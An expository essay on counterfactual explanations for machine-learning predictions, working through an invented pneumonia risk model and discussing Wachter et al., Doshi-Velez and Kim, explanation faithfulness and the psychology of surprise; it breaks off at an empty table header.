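# Using counterfactuals to understand a model's unexpected predictions

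## What a counterfactual explanation of a prediction is

A counterfactual explanation of a prediction is a statement that a model would have given a different output if some of its inputs had been different. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives an example that later papers often reuse, in which a bank turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The explanation pairs a different input with a different output and doesn't describe the inside of the model, so anyone who can run the model can check it, even when the model is too large for anyone to read.

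The idea is older than machine learning. Shmueli, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *From What Ifs to Insights*, trace it to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 held that "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the closest possible world in which A holds. By their account David Martens and Foster Provost brought it to the explanation of predictions in 2014. Those two wanted to know why a classifier had labelled a website as adult content, and they answered by finding the words whose absence would have changed the label. (Martens is an author of both papers, but Wachter and colleagues also single out the 2014 work as the closest to their own.)

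Wachter and colleagues list three reasons to want a counterfactual explanation: to understand a decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better one next time. Much of the literature focuses on the third, which it calls recourse. A doctor or loan officer who gets an unexpected prediction from a model they work with wants to understand the decision. What counts as a good explanation depends on the reason for wanting it. Ferrario and Loi (2020) observe in *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* that nobody can follow a recommendation to become younger. But someone who only wants to know how a model behaves can enter a younger age and learn something from the result.

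### Features, predictions and thresholds

A predictive model takes a list of facts about one case, called features, and returns an output. Features might include a patient's age, an applicant's income, or the presence of a particular word on a web page. Developers usually build the model by fitting it to past records. Shmueli and colleagues use "prediction" only for the class that the model assigns to a case, such as "high risk" or "low risk". Many models first produce a number, though, which most people would also call a prediction.

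A model's prediction usually affects a person only through a further step, a decision based on that prediction. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) stresses this distinction. A credit model may estimate an applicant's probability of default, but the bank decides whether to lend by setting a threshold at which the answer changes from yes to no. It may base that threshold on something other than the raw probability. A bank that charges a high interest rate can profitably lend to someone with a fairly high chance of default, so the same model can lead to two different decisions about the same person.

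An output can therefore puzzle someone for two reasons. The model may have produced a surprising number, or the number may be about what the person would have guessed but the cut-off is set somewhere they didn't expect.

### From a changed case to an explanation

Shmueli and colleagues define a counterfactual as an if-then statement whose "if" part is untrue or unrealized. Making one about a prediction means changing one or more features of the original input and running the model again. The altered input is a changed case. (Papers also call it a counterfactual example, a counterfactual instance or simply a counterfactual, which is easy to confuse with the statement built from it.) If the output differs, the changed case supports a counterfactual explanation. In *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023) write the question this explanation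 answers as "Why f(x) and not c'?", where x is the input, f(x) is the model's output for it, and c' is another output the model might have given.

Researchers in causal inference, who estimate what a drug or a policy does, also use the word "counterfactual". They choose the "if" beforehand (this patient did not get the drug) and try to estimate the "then". Explaining a prediction reverses this, as Shmueli and colleagues put it. The "then" is a different output, and the task is to find an "if" that produces it. This has a great practical advantage, because the counterfactual outcome can be observed. Nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has taken it, but Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that one can change a computer system's inputs and observe the output. That observation is about the system and may not hold for the world outside it.

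Definitions differ on how much must change for something to count as a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues explain a score p by stating that the model returned p because certain variables had the values they had, and that it would have returned a different score p' if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed the same. Strictly read, any change in the score is enough, although they go on to search for the smallest change to the variables that reaches a chosen target score. Fernández-Loría and colleagues define an explanation more strictly, as a set of features that meets two conditions: replacing the values of the whole set changes the decision, and replacing the values of any smaller part of the set does not. The second condition excludes unnecessary features. If a higher income alone would have secured a loan, "a higher income and a different postcode"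 fails this condition, even if making both changes would also have secured the loan.

Even under the stricter definition, one decision can have several explanations. Suppose a bank's system flags a card payment because it was made abroad and in a casino, both of which are unusual for the cardholder. If the system would have approved both a casino payment at home and a grocery purchase abroad, Fernández-Loría and colleagues would accept either feature as an explanation, and neither would be more correct than the other.

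In a medical example, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network on a database about diabetes in women of Pima heritage. The network takes eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies, and returns a risk score between 0 and 1. They then searched for changes to a given woman's data that would bring her score to 0.5. For one woman, the answer was a two-hour serum insulin level of 154.3, which gives a score of 0.51. Another needed two changes at once, a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. A clinician can understand either statement quickly, but each gives very little information about a network with eight inputs and two hidden layers.

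Such a statement also holds only for the version of the model that someone ran. Ferrario and Loi describe how a borrower could do exactly what an explanation recommended and be refused again because the bank had retrained its model in the meantime. Likewise, a changed case that a doctor remembers from last year may not hold for this year's version of the software.

### How this differs from a list of important features

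A more familiar way to explain a prediction is to give each feature an importance score for how much it contributed to the output, as the popular methods LIME and SHAP do. These scores rank the features, whereas a counterfactual explanation gives a specific change that is enough to alter the prediction.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues use a toy system to show that a feature can have a large importance weight without affecting the decision. The system has three yes-or-no features, A, B and C, all equal to 1. Its score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC, which comes to 22, and it acts whenever the score is at least 1. SHAP weights each feature by how much adding it raises the score, averaged over every order of adding the three. It gives A and B a weight of 6 each and C a weight of 10, even though C never affects the decision. If A or B is present, the score is at least 1 without C, and if both are absent,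 adding C leaves the score at 0.

Computing the weights for the decision instead of the score fixes this and gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But a second system, which acts only when A and B are both present, has the same three weights. Changing the decision requires removing both A and B in the first system, but only one of them in the second. Someone who saw only the weights could not tell which of these changes would have been enough.

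Counterfactual explanations overlap with feature attribution, since one can generate many counterfactuals and compute feature importance scores from them. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) does this and finds that the two approaches still differ, because counterfactuals mostly show whether a feature was necessary for the output, while attribution methods tend to show whether it was sufficient.

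### An invented pneumonia model

A small invented example makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose that a hospital has a model that estimates a pneumonia patient's risk of death from three features. It first computes a number z:

z = −5 + 0.05 × age + 1 (if the patient has low blood pressure) − 1.5 (if the patient has asthma)

It then converts z into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The conversion maps any z to a risk between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives a risk of 50%, and lower values give lower risks. The hospital has set the decision threshold at 20%, so the advice is to admit the patient if the risk is at least 20% and not to admit them if it is lower.

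A 70-year-old patient arrives with low blood pressure and asthma. So z = −5 + 3.5 + 1 − 1.5 = −2, the risk is 11.9%, and the advice is against admission. The doctor expected the opposite, given the patient's age, low blood pressure and chronic airway disease, since pneumonia is a lung infection. The doctor can't see the formula, only its inputs and outputs, and so tries changing some of the inputs.

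| Case | z | Risk of death | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient as recorded | −2.00 | 11.9% | Do not admit |
| Same patient, normal blood pressure | −3.00 | 4.7% | Do not admit |
| Same patient, no asthma | −0.50 | 37.8% | Admit |
| Same patient, aged 82 | −1.40 | 19.8% | Do not admit |
| Same patient, aged 83 | −1.35 | 20.6% | Admit |

Normal blood pressure lowers the risk, as it should, but doesn't change the advice. Two of the other changes reverse the advice, and each supports a true counterfactual explanation: "without asthma, the advice would have been to admit" and "at 83, the advice would have been to admit". Each changes only one feature, so neither includes an unnecessary change.

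These counterfactuals are not equally useful to this doctor. Everyone expects the risk of dying from pneumonia to rise with age, so a doctor who learns that the patient would have crossed the threshold at 83 may reasonably conclude that the model is working properly and the patient is just not old enough. The asthma counterfactual is odd because taking away a lung disease more than triples the estimated risk. The model treats asthma as strongly protective, with the −1.5 term cutting the odds of death to less than a quarter of what they would otherwise be. No doctor believes that asthma itself protects patients in this way. A very similar result has turned up in a real hospital study.

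If the doctor had seen only the age case, the asthma term would have stayed hidden. Wachter and colleagues warn that when a changed case leaves a feature alone, this is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant. For example, they trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, then looked for changes that would bring each student to an average prediction. The changed cases altered both race and the exam score for the black students but only the exam score for the white students, although race was an input for every student. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) leaves counterfactual methods out of its comparison because the closest changed case may contain no information about the feature the user wants to know about.

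Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe the same weakness from the point of view of a person refused credit. A counterfactual explanation highlights some features and leaves out the rest, and it tends to pick out near misses. An applicant may get helpful advice but never learn which other features the model counted heavily against her. The age case is such a near miss. The way the software measures how close a changed case is to the original determines which of the two a doctor sees.

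An importance score would also have shown the doctor, through its negative sign, that asthma lowered the prediction, but not that asthma alone keeps this patient below the threshold.

Whether removing the asthma reverses the advice depends on the hospital's threshold as well as on the model. If the hospital had set the threshold at 40%, removing the asthma would still have raised the risk to 37.8%, but without changing the advice. A search for single changes that reverse the advice would then have missed asthma, even though the same faulty-looking term was still in the formula. With a threshold of 10%, the hospital would have admitted the patient, and the doctor would have had no reason to look. The risk figure in each changed case is therefore worth reading along with the advice.

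The doctor now knows something true and rather alarming about how the model handles this patient. Is this the result of a mistake in the model, something peculiar in the records behind it, or a real pattern that the doctor has not thought of? The patient is still waiting for a bed or a discharge. Does seeing the changed case help the doctor decide whether to follow the model's advice?

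## What Doshi-Velez and Kim claimed, and where counterfactuals enter

The doctor with the pneumonia patient changed one input at a time and found that asthma was lowering the estimated risk. The same approach could serve as a general method for explaining any unexpected prediction, by changing the inputs until the prediction changes. Most of the argument for this view comes from two 2017 papers. Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, co-wrote both, so it is easy to confuse their claims, but counterfactuals have quite different roles in them.

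### Incompleteness

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something to a person, or to present it "in understandable terms". They adapted this definition from a dictionary, and concede that explanation itself has no settled formal definition. Their definition makes a model's interpretability depend partly on who is looking at it.

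Doshi-Velez and Kim don't think every system needs to be interpretable. Machines that sort letters by postal code, for example, don't need to explain their decisions. A system can do without explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system so thoroughly that they trust it anyway. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that interpretability is needed when developers have formalised the problem incompletely. To build a model, someone has to turn an aim into a quantity that a computer can optimise, and that quantity may leave out part of the aim.

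Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness produces an error of unknown size, because nobody has written down what is missing. In the invented pneumonia model, an 11.9% risk of death is uncertain in the ordinary way, because about 12 in 100 such patients would die and nobody knows which. But hospitals also admit patients to give them oxygen or relieve their pain, and an error bar around the 11.9% doesn't account for those needs because the model predicts only death.

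Doshi-Velez and Kim give five situations in which the formal problem falls short of the real one. A scientist wants knowledge but can't state beforehand what would count as knowledge. A complex system has too many possible inputs to test them all. A lender wants a fair model, but fairness is too abstract to write fully into code. A clinical system may be built to control cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will stick to the treatment. Two clear goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways nobody fully understands. Doshi-Velez and Kim make the fairly modest claim that explanation is one way to make the effects of such gaps visible.

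### Counterfactual simulation as a test of the person

Doshi-Velez and Kim's main complaint is that researchers had been judging interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They propose three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation in their real work. For example, doctors diagnose patients with it, and the experimenter checks whether they catch more errors. Human-grounded evaluation keeps real people but simplifies the task, so researchers can recruit lay volunteers at lower cost. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and scores explanations on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few features they mention. It makes most sense once experiments with people have validated the proxy.

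For human-grounded evaluation they suggest three tasks:

- Binary forced choice: a person sees two explanations and picks the better one.
- Forward simulation: a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output.
- Counterfactual simulation: a person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and says what must change to get a different output.

To run counterfactual simulation on the pneumonia model, an experimenter would show a volunteer the patient's record, the advice not to admit, and an explanation of that advice. The experimenter would then ask what change to the record would turn the advice into "admit". A volunteer who answered "no asthma" or "thirteen years older" would have understood something about the model.

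Counterfactuals enter the paper here, as a way to test explanations. The explanation that the volunteer reads could be a decision tree, a list of weights or anything else, and Doshi-Velez and Kim don't recommend that it be a changed case, so it is a mistake to cite them for the view that counterfactuals explain models.

### The stronger claim in the legal report

The other paper comes much closer to that view. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, report the conclusions of a working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. The group asked what kind of explanation American law demands of people and whether software could provide the same. Its governing principle is that an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input decided or influenced the output. To do so, it should answer at least one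 of these questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

Asking what happens when a factor changes is most helpful, they think, when the factor has both proper and improper uses. An observer changes the factor and compares the effect with what they would have expected. For example, the doctor doesn't object to a pneumonia model using asthma, but expects asthma to raise the predicted risk.

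The working group doesn't want an explanation for every decision, because explanations take time. A doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients. The group thinks people are entitled to an explanation when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, knowing whether it was wrong has some value, and there is reason to suspect an error. The reason can be an unexpected input, output or context. A surgeon who postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon is using a suspect input. A self-driving car that swerves off an empty road has produced a suspect output. Company directors who could enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense are deciding in a suspect context, even if each decision looks fine. The advice to send home an elderly patient with low blood pressure and a lung disease is a suspect output.

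Doshi-Velez and colleagues turn this into a technical requirement, which they call local counterfactual faithfulness. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because of her income, and her income then rises, she can reasonably expect to get the loan. They expect an explanation to hold only for related cases. An explanation about a frail, elderly patient should still hold for a slightly less frail one, but not necessarily for a young person with cancer.

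The formal version treats the explanation as a separate rule, e, for a particular case x. The rule takes the same inputs as the model f and returns an output of its own. It is locally faithful if

e(x′) = f(x′) for every x′ that differs from x by a small change.

Anyone can check this by running both, so a regulator could measure how often an explanation system is faithful and require it to be faithful in a certain share of cases.

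Put the two papers together and they yield an argument that neither sets out in full:

1. People need an explanation when nobody has fully specified the problem a model is meant to solve.
2. An explanation should show whether a factor was decisive.
3. Whether a factor was decisive is a question about changed cases.
4. Anyone who can run a model can try as many changed cases as they like without opening it.
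5. So changed cases give a systematic route to explanation.

### A good track record as a substitute

There is a serious case that even a badly specified problem doesn't require explanations, and Doshi-Velez and Kim have made part of it themselves. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, point out that if a goal such as safety can be quantified, testers can measure whether a system meets it without understanding the model. They can count a self-driving car's near misses, or compare experts who use a medical imaging system with experts who don't. Such measurements can also reveal small disparities that build up over thousands of loan decisions and that a person examining single decisions would miss. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, summarise a related argument by the philosopher Maya Krishnan, who doubts that interpretability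 is a useful unifying concept and would rather people focus on the goals it is supposed to serve.

The argument is strong when applied to the pneumonia model. If a hospital has found that fewer patients die when doctors follow the model's advice, a doctor has a good reason to follow it, whatever is in the formula.

The reply is that someone has to decide beforehand what to measure. Kim and Doshi-Velez accept that performance monitoring won't reveal that a system is failing a group nobody thought to track, or why its errors happen. A hospital that counted deaths among all its pneumonia patients could easily miss a problem among those with asthma. Doshi-Velez and colleagues add that overall statistics can't establish who was to blame for a particular decision.

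This reply works best when the problem is incompletely specified, because then nobody has a full list of things to measure. It doesn't show that a doctor always needs an explanation. A good record on patients very similar to this one might help more than any number of changed cases, and a guarantee built into the model might help even more. Kim and Doshi-Velez describe monotone models, whose developers ensure that raising a given feature can only move the output in one direction. If the developers had ensured that asthma could never lower the risk, the doctor would have had nothing to puzzle over, but they would have needed to think of asthma beforehand.

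### What a decisive factor leaves out

European law has moved some way towards the idea that an explanation should say what would have changed the result. In a case from Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit too low. In *Automated credit assessment*, its press release on the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2025) states that the customer is entitled to an explanation, and that merely handing over the algorithm would not be one. It adds that it "could" be appropriate to tell the customer how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual provides this kind of information, which the Court's wording permits but does not require.

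Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, object to the legal premise itself. When judges or officials give reasons, they identify the factors behind a decision and also argue that it was the right one. Knowing that they will have to justify the decision makes them decide more carefully. Software isn't affected in this way, because an explanation produced after a prediction has no effect on the prediction. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues worry that such an explanation can do little more than make people accept the outcome.

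They are right that a decisive factor is not a justification. Learning that asthma decided the advice doesn't tell the doctor whether it should have, and the working group's own procedure leaves that to the observer's expectations. But the objection is aimed mainly at decisions that humans no longer make. In the hospital, a doctor still decides and may have to give reasons to the patient or a colleague. The doctor can use a changed case as evidence without anyone having to accept it as a justification.

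Asking whether "a certain factor" was decisive also raises a more mechanical difficulty. Take a second 70-year-old who has asthma but normal blood pressure. The invented formula gives z = −5 + 3.5 − 1.5 = −3, a risk of 4.7%, and the advice is not to admit. Without asthma the risk would be 18.2%, which is still below the 20% threshold. With asthma but low blood pressure it would be 11.9%. An observer who changed one factor at a time would therefore find neither decisive. But changing both raises the risk to 37.8%, and the advice becomes to admit. The question about decisive factors is still a question about changed cases, but it has to cover combinations of factors as well as single ones.

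### What someone must know before querying the model

Doshi-Velez and colleagues rely heavily on being able to probe a model from outside. To find out whether race improperly affected a loan decision, an investigator can run the system again with only the race changed. If the outcome changes improperly, they think this is a legally sufficient explanation. The investigator doesn't need to know how the software works, so the company can keep its trade secrets.

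This seems right, but "anyone who can run a model" excludes many people who want an explanation. For example, a borrower who has been refused a loan usually can't run the bank's software. The working group therefore recommends that designers store the data from each decision, so that someone can reconstruct and probe the decision later.

The working group itself raises a bigger problem, which is that an investigator can change only what the system represents. Some systems take in pixels or readings from many sensors, and a clinical system may take in tens of thousands of variables, while a doctor thinks in terms such as sepsis or hypertension. Developers can train a system to map its inputs to such terms, but usually only if they know the terms in advance and have plenty of examples labeled with them. Even then, it can be hard to build the changed case. Testing whether a security camera system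 discriminates by gender would require a second face identical to the first except in gender. And if the data have never included age, investigators can't tell which other variables are standing in for it. A human decision-maker can answer a new question after the fact, but the working group thinks an AI system may need more training data to do so.

This caveat is in tension with the claim about incompleteness. Under that claim, people most need explanations when they can't list in advance everything that matters, but probing works best when they can. The objection to relying on performance evidence was that someone must choose beforehand what to measure. Similarly, someone who probes a model must choose beforehand which changes to make to a case.

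Kim and Doshi-Velez argue that methods that try to expose all the relevant factors, not just those someone asked about, can uncover flaws nobody was looking for. A program that tried changing each recorded feature in turn would have found the asthma effect even if no doctor had suspected it, but only because the hospital recorded asthma. If the records had contained inhaler prescriptions but no diagnoses, the doctor would have seen that removing an inhaler raised the predicted risk of death, and would have had to guess what the inhaler stood for.

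A program can't try every changed case either. Thirty yes-or-no features already have more than a billion combinations, so any practical search has to leave most of them out. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that one reason for wanting explanations is that testing every input is impossible.

### A rule that is faithful and useless

An explanation can have local counterfactual faithfulness without explaining the model's advice, as the invented model shows. The original patient is 70, with low blood pressure and asthma. If "small changes" means any age from 65 to 75 and either kind of blood pressure, with the asthma unchanged, the highest risk in the range is 14.8%, for a 75-year-old with low blood pressure. That is below the threshold, so the rule "never admit" matches the model's advice for every patient in the range and is perfectly faithful by the formal definition. The doctor learns from the rule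 that the advice is stable across this range, but the rule mentions no factors, so it doesn't explain why the model advised against admitting this patient.

The natural fix is to count removing the asthma as a small change too. The working group would probably accept this, since it gives a change of race as an example. With whole-number ages, there are 22 cases with asthma and another 22 without it. The table compares "never admit" with a rule that does mention asthma.

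| Rule | Agrees with the model when asthma stays fixed | Agrees with the model when asthma varies too |
|---|---|---|
| Never admit | 22 of 22 cases | 30 of 44 cases |
| Admit unless the patient has asthma | 22 of 22 cases | 36 of 44 cases |

With asthma fixed, the definition doesn't distinguish the useless rule from the useful one. Varying asthma distinguishes them, but whoever sets the test has to think of doing so, and "never admit" is still faithful in 68% of cases. A regulator who required faithfulness in only two-thirds of cases would have to accept that rule.

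Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, give an even starker example, an "explanation" that just repeats the prediction. They call it perfectly faithful because it depends on the model, is specific to the case and isn't made up, but it is obviously worthless. Other definitions of faithfulness don't resolve the problem. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), the definitions in use differ so much that an explanation can pass under one and fail under another.

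A changed case avoids part of this trouble because the doctor gets it by running the model itself rather than a rule that imitates the model, so the output is necessarily the model's own. But *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that an explanation can match the model's predictions perfectly and still not faithfully describe how the model behaves.

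### How far one changed case reaches

People usually generalize from the one case they have seen. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old who is refused a loan and learns that she would have got it with $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She will naturally assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and has saved the money. She may also assume that it applies to other people like her. The explanation guarantees none of this. With some models, including random forests (a common method that combines many decision trees), going slightly beyond the recommended change can result in a refusal again.

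In the 2025 paper, Günther and colleagues prove a theorem that formalizes this worry. They consider all the functions that the model might be, given what someone already knows about it. P is the set of those functions that agree with the model's prediction for the case being explained, and E is the subset of P for which the explanation is also valid. The explanation is informative if E is less complex than P, where complexity means how well the functions in a set can fit random labels. If someone knows only that the model is a differentiable function, a counterfactual explanation is not informative. Roughly, one can bend a smooth curve to pass through one more point and leave it almost unchanged everywhere else, so learning about that point rules out very little.

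Counterfactual explanations do become informative if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In the invented model, one extra year of age never changes the risk by more than 1.25 percentage points. Suppose the hospital guaranteed this to the doctor, who has seen that the 70-year-old patient's risk would be 37.8% without asthma. That is 17.8 points above the threshold, so an age difference of 14 years could not bring the risk down to the threshold. The doctor could therefore conclude that the model would advise admitting any patient between 56 and 84 with low blood pressure and no asthma. Without the guarantee, the doctor could conclude this only for patients aged 70.

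Doshi-Velez and colleagues did assume something of the kind, writing that developers already train AI systems to have relatively simple decision boundaries, so that tiny changes to the input don't have large and chaotic effects. That may be true of many models, but a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether it is true of the model being explained. Günther and colleagues would make the provider attach a card to each explanation that describes where it holds. In their example, which uses a model trained on German credit data, the applicant learns that saving 100 Deutschmarks would secure the loan, that saving more would also work, and that the advice no longer holds if the applicant opens a checking account. Few people would have guessed that last condition from the counterfactual alone.

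Changed cases are still useful to the doctor despite the theorem, which concerns what a single explanation reveals about the model in general. The doctor also wanted to know whether asthma decided the advice for this patient, and can find that out for certain by running the model once on the changed case. Someone who can run the model many times can also check the neighbouring cases instead of assuming that they behave alike.

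The argument therefore doesn't support a description as strong as "systematic route to explanation." Chen and colleagues suggest treating methods like this more modestly, as diagnostic tools, much as an X-ray can find a broken bone without providing a general understanding of the patient's health. They want researchers to test each tool on a well-defined problem before anyone relies on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly write that the claim of a piece of research should match the type of its evaluation.

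Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability by what a human can understand. By that standard, the argument is also missing a premise, that seeing a changed case helps a person understand the model. Only experiments with people can establish that premise, and counterfactual simulation is one way to run them.

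## When a prediction counts as unexpected

A prediction is unexpected only in comparison with something else. When the invented model predicts an 11.9% risk of death for the pneumonia patient, a doctor can compare that with their own forecast for the patient, their forecast of the model's output, what later happens to the patient, and a rule about who should get a bed. The prediction can agree with some of these and conflict with others, and a counterfactual helps with some conflicts much more than with others.

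### Four things a prediction can differ from

A doctor who examines the patient and puts the risk at about 30% disagrees with the model about the patient. Records of similar patients might show which estimate is closer to the truth.

Predicting the model's output is different from judging the patient's risk. Suppose a second doctor has used the software for a year and has noticed that it gives low risks to people with asthma. She also thinks the patient is in danger, but she expected a figure of roughly 11.9%, so she disagrees with the model without being surprised by it. A third doctor has seen the patient sitting up and eating, and thinks the risk is low. But he has only seen the model's predictions for people without asthma, and it gives 37.8% for a 70-year-old with low blood pressure and no asthma. He expects a similar figure here, so the 11.9% surprises him even though he agrees that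 the risk is low.

If the patient goes home and dies, the advice looks bad in hindsight, though it may have looked ordinary at the time. One death doesn't refute an estimate of 11.9%, but a longer record can. If the estimate is right, about six of every 50 such patients sent home should die, and fifteen deaths would be very unlikely. This check fails if doctors overrule the advice and admit the patients, because the hospital's care may be why they survived.

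The model's advice can conflict with a rule even when its estimate is exactly right. Suppose the hospital's written policy is to admit everyone over 65 with low blood pressure. The model's advice breaks that policy, and data on deaths aren't enough to decide which to follow, because the hospital may have adopted the policy for reasons other than preventing deaths.

The asthma counterfactual is most useful to the third doctor, who predicted the model's output incorrectly, because it shows him what he missed. It shows the first doctor the probable source of the disagreement about the patient, but not whether the doctor or the model is right. It helps very little for someone who objects that the advice breaks hospital policy.

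### Surprise and error

The legal working group treated an unexpected output as a reason to suspect an error and ask for an explanation. It is a weaker reason if the person it surprised is often surprised by outputs that turn out to be right.

Suppose the model's advice is wrong for 10 patients in every 100. A doctor is surprised by the advice in 7 of those 10 cases, and in 18 of the 90 cases where it is right. The advice is therefore wrong in 7 of the 25 cases that surprise the doctor, or 28%. That is nearly three times the overall error rate of 10%, but the model is still right in most of the cases that surprise this doctor. A less discerning doctor, surprised by a fifth of the wrong advice and a fifth of the right advice, would have 20 surprises, 2 of them errors. That is 10%, the same as the overall error rate, so this doctor's surprise is not evidence that the advice is wrong.

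Three of the ten errors didn't surprise even the better doctor. If people look for an explanation only when something seems odd, they will never examine those three.

### Where the feeling of surprise comes from

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argued in *Norm Theory* (1986) that people often judge an event against alternatives that come to mind after it happens, rather than against an earlier forecast. Some of these alternatives are remembered and others imagined, and the event seems abnormal if they come to mind easily and differ from what happened. On this view, a doctor may have had no number in mind before looking at the screen. Seeing 11.9% reminds the doctor of other frail patients with low blood pressure who did badly, and the estimate then looks too low.

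People who are asked what they expected after seeing a model's prediction may describe an alternative they thought of only because they saw it. Researchers who want a real forecast have to ask for it before showing the prediction.

Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski applied a similar idea to causes in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (1986). An event usually has many necessary conditions, and people tend to pick one that is abnormal for the setting as the cause. Nobody explains a house fire by the oxygen in the air, although the fire needed it. But oxygen would be a natural explanation for a fire in part of a factory that is normally kept free of it.

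Their account helps explain why the doctor finds the asthma counterfactual more interesting than the one about being 83. Having asthma is abnormal for a pneumonia patient, but being 70 rather than 83 isn't, so asthma sounds like a cause and "not being old enough" doesn't. What sounds abnormal depends on the listener, though. In a clinic that treats only people with asthma, the patient's blood pressure might stand out instead.

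In *Why Some Surprises Are More Surprising Than Others* (2015), Meadhbh Foster and Mark Keane propose that the feeling of surprise is a person's sense of how much work it will take to explain an event. In eight experiments they found, among other things, that a partial explanation made an outcome less surprising, and that people found an outcome more surprising when they had to come up with three explanations rather than one.

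A low probability may not be enough to make a prediction surprising. It may also matter whether the person already has an explanation, even a false one. For example, a doctor who assumes that someone mistyped the patient's age may hardly be surprised by a prediction of 11.9%. If so, removing surprise is a poor test of an explanation, because a false explanation can do it too.

### What people change when they imagine another outcome

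Kahneman had earlier studied "if only" thoughts with Amos Tversky. In one of their stories, a man dies in a collision at a junction on his way home from work. Some readers learned that he had left at an unusual time, and others that he had taken an unusual route. When readers completed the thought "if only...", they tended to replace the unusual detail with a normal one. Reaching the junction a few seconds earlier would also have saved him, but people don't think of that kind of change.

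Later experiments found other patterns in how people imagine events going differently, which Ruth Byrne described for AI researchers in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). People more readily imagine changing an action than a failure to act. They prefer to change what someone could have controlled, and in a series of unrelated events they tend to change the most recent one.

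Like the few seconds at the junction, the age-83 counterfactual is true and sufficient but unlikely to occur to anyone. A doctor imagining how the advice could have differed would probably start with the patient's low blood pressure and asthma, because they are unusual. That habit works well here, because it leads to the asthma term within two tries.

The habit can also mislead. Suppose the formula had another term that lowered the risk for anyone living in a town. Most of the hospital's patients live in towns, so few doctors would think of changing that feature. People are least likely to try changing features that look normal, but a model can depend on those as heavily as on any others.

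### Explanations that begin from an expectation

In *Explaining Decision-Tree Predictions by Addressing Potential Conflicts between Predictions and Plausible Expectations*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2021) built a program that works out what a person is likely to expect a decision tree to predict and addresses that expectation directly. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of tests on the features, and the usual explanation only lists the results along the path. They used one tree to decide whether a nursery should accept a child with priority, put the child on a waiting list or reject the application, and another to predict whether a telephone customer would leave the company.

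The program can't know what a person expects, so it derives a "plausible expectation" from the data. It takes one feature value, such as good current childcare, and compares how often each outcome occurs among applicants with that value and among all applicants. A conflict arises when the tree predicts a different outcome from the one these frequencies suggest. Maruf and colleagues define four types of conflict and illustrate them with nursery examples.

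| Type of conflict | What the data suggest | What the tree predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted outcome looked unlikely | Children with very insecure childcare go on the waiting list less often than applicants overall (19% against 34%) | Waiting list |
| A particular other outcome looked more likely | Children with good childcare go on the waiting list more often than they get priority (54% against 11%) | Priority |
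| Another outcome looked more likely, and the feature has no effect | Children whose parents have ordinary jobs go on the waiting list more often than they get priority (47% against 19%) | Priority, whatever the parents' jobs |
| The outcome is as expected, but the feature has no effect | Children whose parents have demanding jobs get priority more often than applicants overall (46% against 32%) | Priority, whatever the parents' jobs |

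The text for each conflict first states the expectation ("From the data, one might expect that...") and then describes what the tree has learned instead. If a feature turns out not to matter, the description starts with that. For the child with good childcare, the text explains that among children in average health whose parents have demanding jobs, those with good childcare are almost certain to get priority.

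A contrastive explanation for the pneumonia patient might read: "One might expect a 70-year-old with low blood pressure to be at high risk. However, the system has learned that among such patients, those with asthma are at low risk." This points the doctor to the asthma without changing any details of the case.

Maruf and colleagues tested their texts on 83 people, 41 with the nursery tree and 42 with the telephone tree. Participants played the director of the nursery or a sales representative of the company. For each case, they saw the features and the relevant percentages, then guessed the outcome before seeing the tree's prediction. They compared two explanations side by side, one that only listed the path and one that also addressed the conflict. They rated both from 1 to 5 on several scales and chose a favourite. Their guesses show what they expected before the tree's prediction could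 influence them.

| Tree | Was the prediction expected? | Preferred the conflict text | Preferred the plain path | Conflict text's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
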